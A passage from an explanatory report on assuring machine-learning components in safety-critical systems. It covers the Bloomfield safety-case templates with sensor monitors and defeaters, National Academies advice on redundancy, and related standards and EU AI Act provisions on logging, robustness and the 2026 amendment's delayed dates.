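Developers can combine proofs, tests and logs in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the consultancy Adelard, wrote safety-case templates for Dstl, the British defence research laboratory. One covers a learned sensor with a monitor that checks the sensor and responds to problems.

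The templates divide a case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. Each step also needs a "side claim", which explains why the lower claims are enough to support the higher one. For a camera that detects objects near a car, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. **State the property.** The top claim is that the sensor and monitor together have a certain safety property. The developer translates this into requirements and argues that they are well defined, complete and valid.
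2. **Make a claim about the sensor.** Trials, simulations and records of its training support a stated level of performance. This can be modest. One of the team's examples of a plausible claim is that a system tracks 80% of the pedestrians who are visible for at least a second.
3. **Make a claim about the guards.** These are the checks inside the monitor. They must detect when the system may be leaving the conditions or behaviour in which it is safe.
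4. **Make a claim about recovery.** The system must have an effective response, such as correcting its course, slowing down, stopping or returning to its starting point.
5. **Justify the combination.** A side claim explains why the sensor, guards and recovery together provide the property in the top claim.
6. **Look for defeaters.** A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the argument for it. The developer answers each one or accepts it as remaining doubt.

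The third step allows three types of guard. An environment guard checks the surroundings, for example with a light sensor that detects when it is too dark for a drone to fly. A behaviour guard checks inputs and outputs against fixed limits. A health guard checks the learned model for signs of trouble.

One possible health guard tests a model on many slightly altered copies of an image, with most of the changes made to the features that most affect its output. If the model still classifies 92 of 100 copies as "pedestrian", the confidence score is 0.92. This check can't replace an environment guard, because a model may give the same wrong answer for every copy of an unfamiliar image.

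Bloomfield and colleagues consider the structure of the case ordinary. The difficult part is the side claim in the fifth step, which requires evidence that no single cause will disable both the sensor and its guards. Their example of such a cause is shared input data. They also limit machine learning to the sensor, because using it in the guards could make the guards impossible to verify.

Their workshops with experts produced a list of defeaters and possible answers, including these:

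| Reason for doubt | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| The sensor and guard find the same situations difficult | Use different types of input or separate computers, or justify a level of dependence and allow for it |
| Overzealous guards make the wider system unsafe | Study the trade-off between misses and false alarms, and simulate the whole system early |
| A guard takes too long | Simplify it, and raise an alert when it struggles to keep up |
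| Nobody detects that the system has left its permitted conditions | Define those conditions clearly and restrict where the system operates |
| The monitor becomes out of date as the sensor or surroundings change | Add a separate argument about how the developer handles changes |

For the Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, this exercise would have focused attention on the recovery claim. The developer would have needed evidence that pulling over was safe after a side impact, including when the software had misjudged where the impact was. A template can't guarantee that anyone asks for that evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias among the sources of doubt, and suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim, which an independent auditor is well placed to do.

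A tiny change in a learned model's input may sharply change its output, which often means that the output is unreliable. The template's monitor may not detect this if both outputs are within the permitted limits.

A safety case for an ensemble has to show how independently its models fail. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each have a recall of 0.9, their majority vote has a recall of 0.991. They expect a developer to look for shared causes of failure before using such a figure. Errors caused by rain may differ between sensors, which makes them easier to notice than an error that every sensor makes because of the same gap in the training data.

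Even a good safety case may not provide a failure rate. Bloomfield and colleagues call calculating overall confidence a research topic, and in many situations the conclusion will be a judgement that the remaining doubts are insignificant.

### The National Academies on architecture

The National Academies base their recommendations on system design on a comparison between a leading image-recognition model and a common target for safety-critical systems. The model was 97.0% accurate on ImageNet, a standard test, so its error rate was 30 million times the target of one in a billion. The comparison is loose, since mistaking one breed of dog for another counts as an error on ImageNet. But the gap is so large that a much fairer comparison would probably still support their conclusion that existing machine-learning methods can't close it alone.

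The committee therefore wants engineers to design systems that meet the target even though their learned components don't. It suggests fault detection, or radar and lidar that still work when the camera's object recognition fails. It also wants learned components to report their uncertainty reliably, so the system can respond to it. For example, a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and get a better view.

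Relying on redundancy alone would require the detectors to err independently. If six detectors did so, each in 3% of cases, they would all be wrong together less than once in a billion cases. The experiments on shared failures make such independence very unlikely.

Frueh (2025) reports in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* that committee member Thomas Dietterich called for redundancy and guardrails that detect likely mistakes and switch to a more reliable backup. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, said developers need safety filters and guardrails every time they use machine learning in a safety-critical setting.

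The National Academies write in their research agenda that these safeguards "may not fully address ML model degradation or recognition problems". A detector for unfamiliar objects, for example, is usually another learned component. Its developers can test it only on unfamiliar objects they have thought of, and they can't check before deployment whether these resemble the ones it will encounter.

The committee recommends that separate teams specify the test data, and treats agreement between independently written requirements as a sign that they are valid. This is sensible, but people who work separately can still share a misconception, as happened with the 27 missile programs.

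The committee also found that researchers mostly evaluate models in isolation, not as part of complete systems in their real surroundings. It calls the evaluation of complete systems "largely a green field", so an auditor who wants a failure rate for the whole system has few established methods.

### Standards and the EU AI Act

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, uses safety cases and requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim, according to the National Academies. The National Academies also cite ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), on functional safety and AI, when they describe how designers combine inherently safe parts, safeguards and predictable human actions. As a technical report, it sets no requirements.

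ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) addresses the safety of AI in road vehicles. In aviation, ASTM F3269 covers run-time assurance. A 2024 concept paper from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, gives guidance on machine learning that assists people or works with them as a team.

The EU's AI Act sets binding requirements on logs and robustness only for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must allow "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system", according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says in *Article 12 Record-Keeping* that the logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the organisations that use the system monitor its operation.

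These purposes don't require that an auditor be able to replay every decision. A developer could record that an agent's call failed without storing the rule's version or the facts the rule used. The log record above is therefore more detailed than the general wording of Article 12 clearly requires.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and developers may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". This wording permits both guard rails and ensembles but requires neither, and the article doesn't define how independent a backup must be.

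Recital 75, part of the Act's introductory text, comes closer to describing a guard rail. As reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX, it suggests mechanisms that let a system "safely interrupt its operation" when certain anomalies occur or when the system operates outside set boundaries.

Article 15 also requires developers to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used to measure it, in its instructions. This requirement comes closest to answering the auditor's question about failure rates. But the article doesn't specify which metrics to use, so it doesn't clearly require separate figures for misses and false alarms.

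None of these duties applies yet. An amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The high-risk duties now start on these dates, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring
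- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason why compliance had become harder than expected.

The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. An AI system has a safety function if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A learned monitor meant to prevent accidents would fit this description, while software meant only for convenience would not.

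*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a study of how Article 15's terms apply to machine learning, confirms that the article covers only high-risk systems. Of the systems discussed earlier, an airline's booking agent is probably not high-risk, while a breast-screening system probably is, because it is a medical device. Articles 12 and 15 don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, because these come under separate product laws.

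The amendment bans certain AI systems that can generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if they lack adequate safeguards. It lists "runtime prompt guardrails" among the possible safeguards. The European Union considers safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce the likelihood of generating it. A developer would therefore need evidence of how well a safeguard works, in addition to a readable rule.
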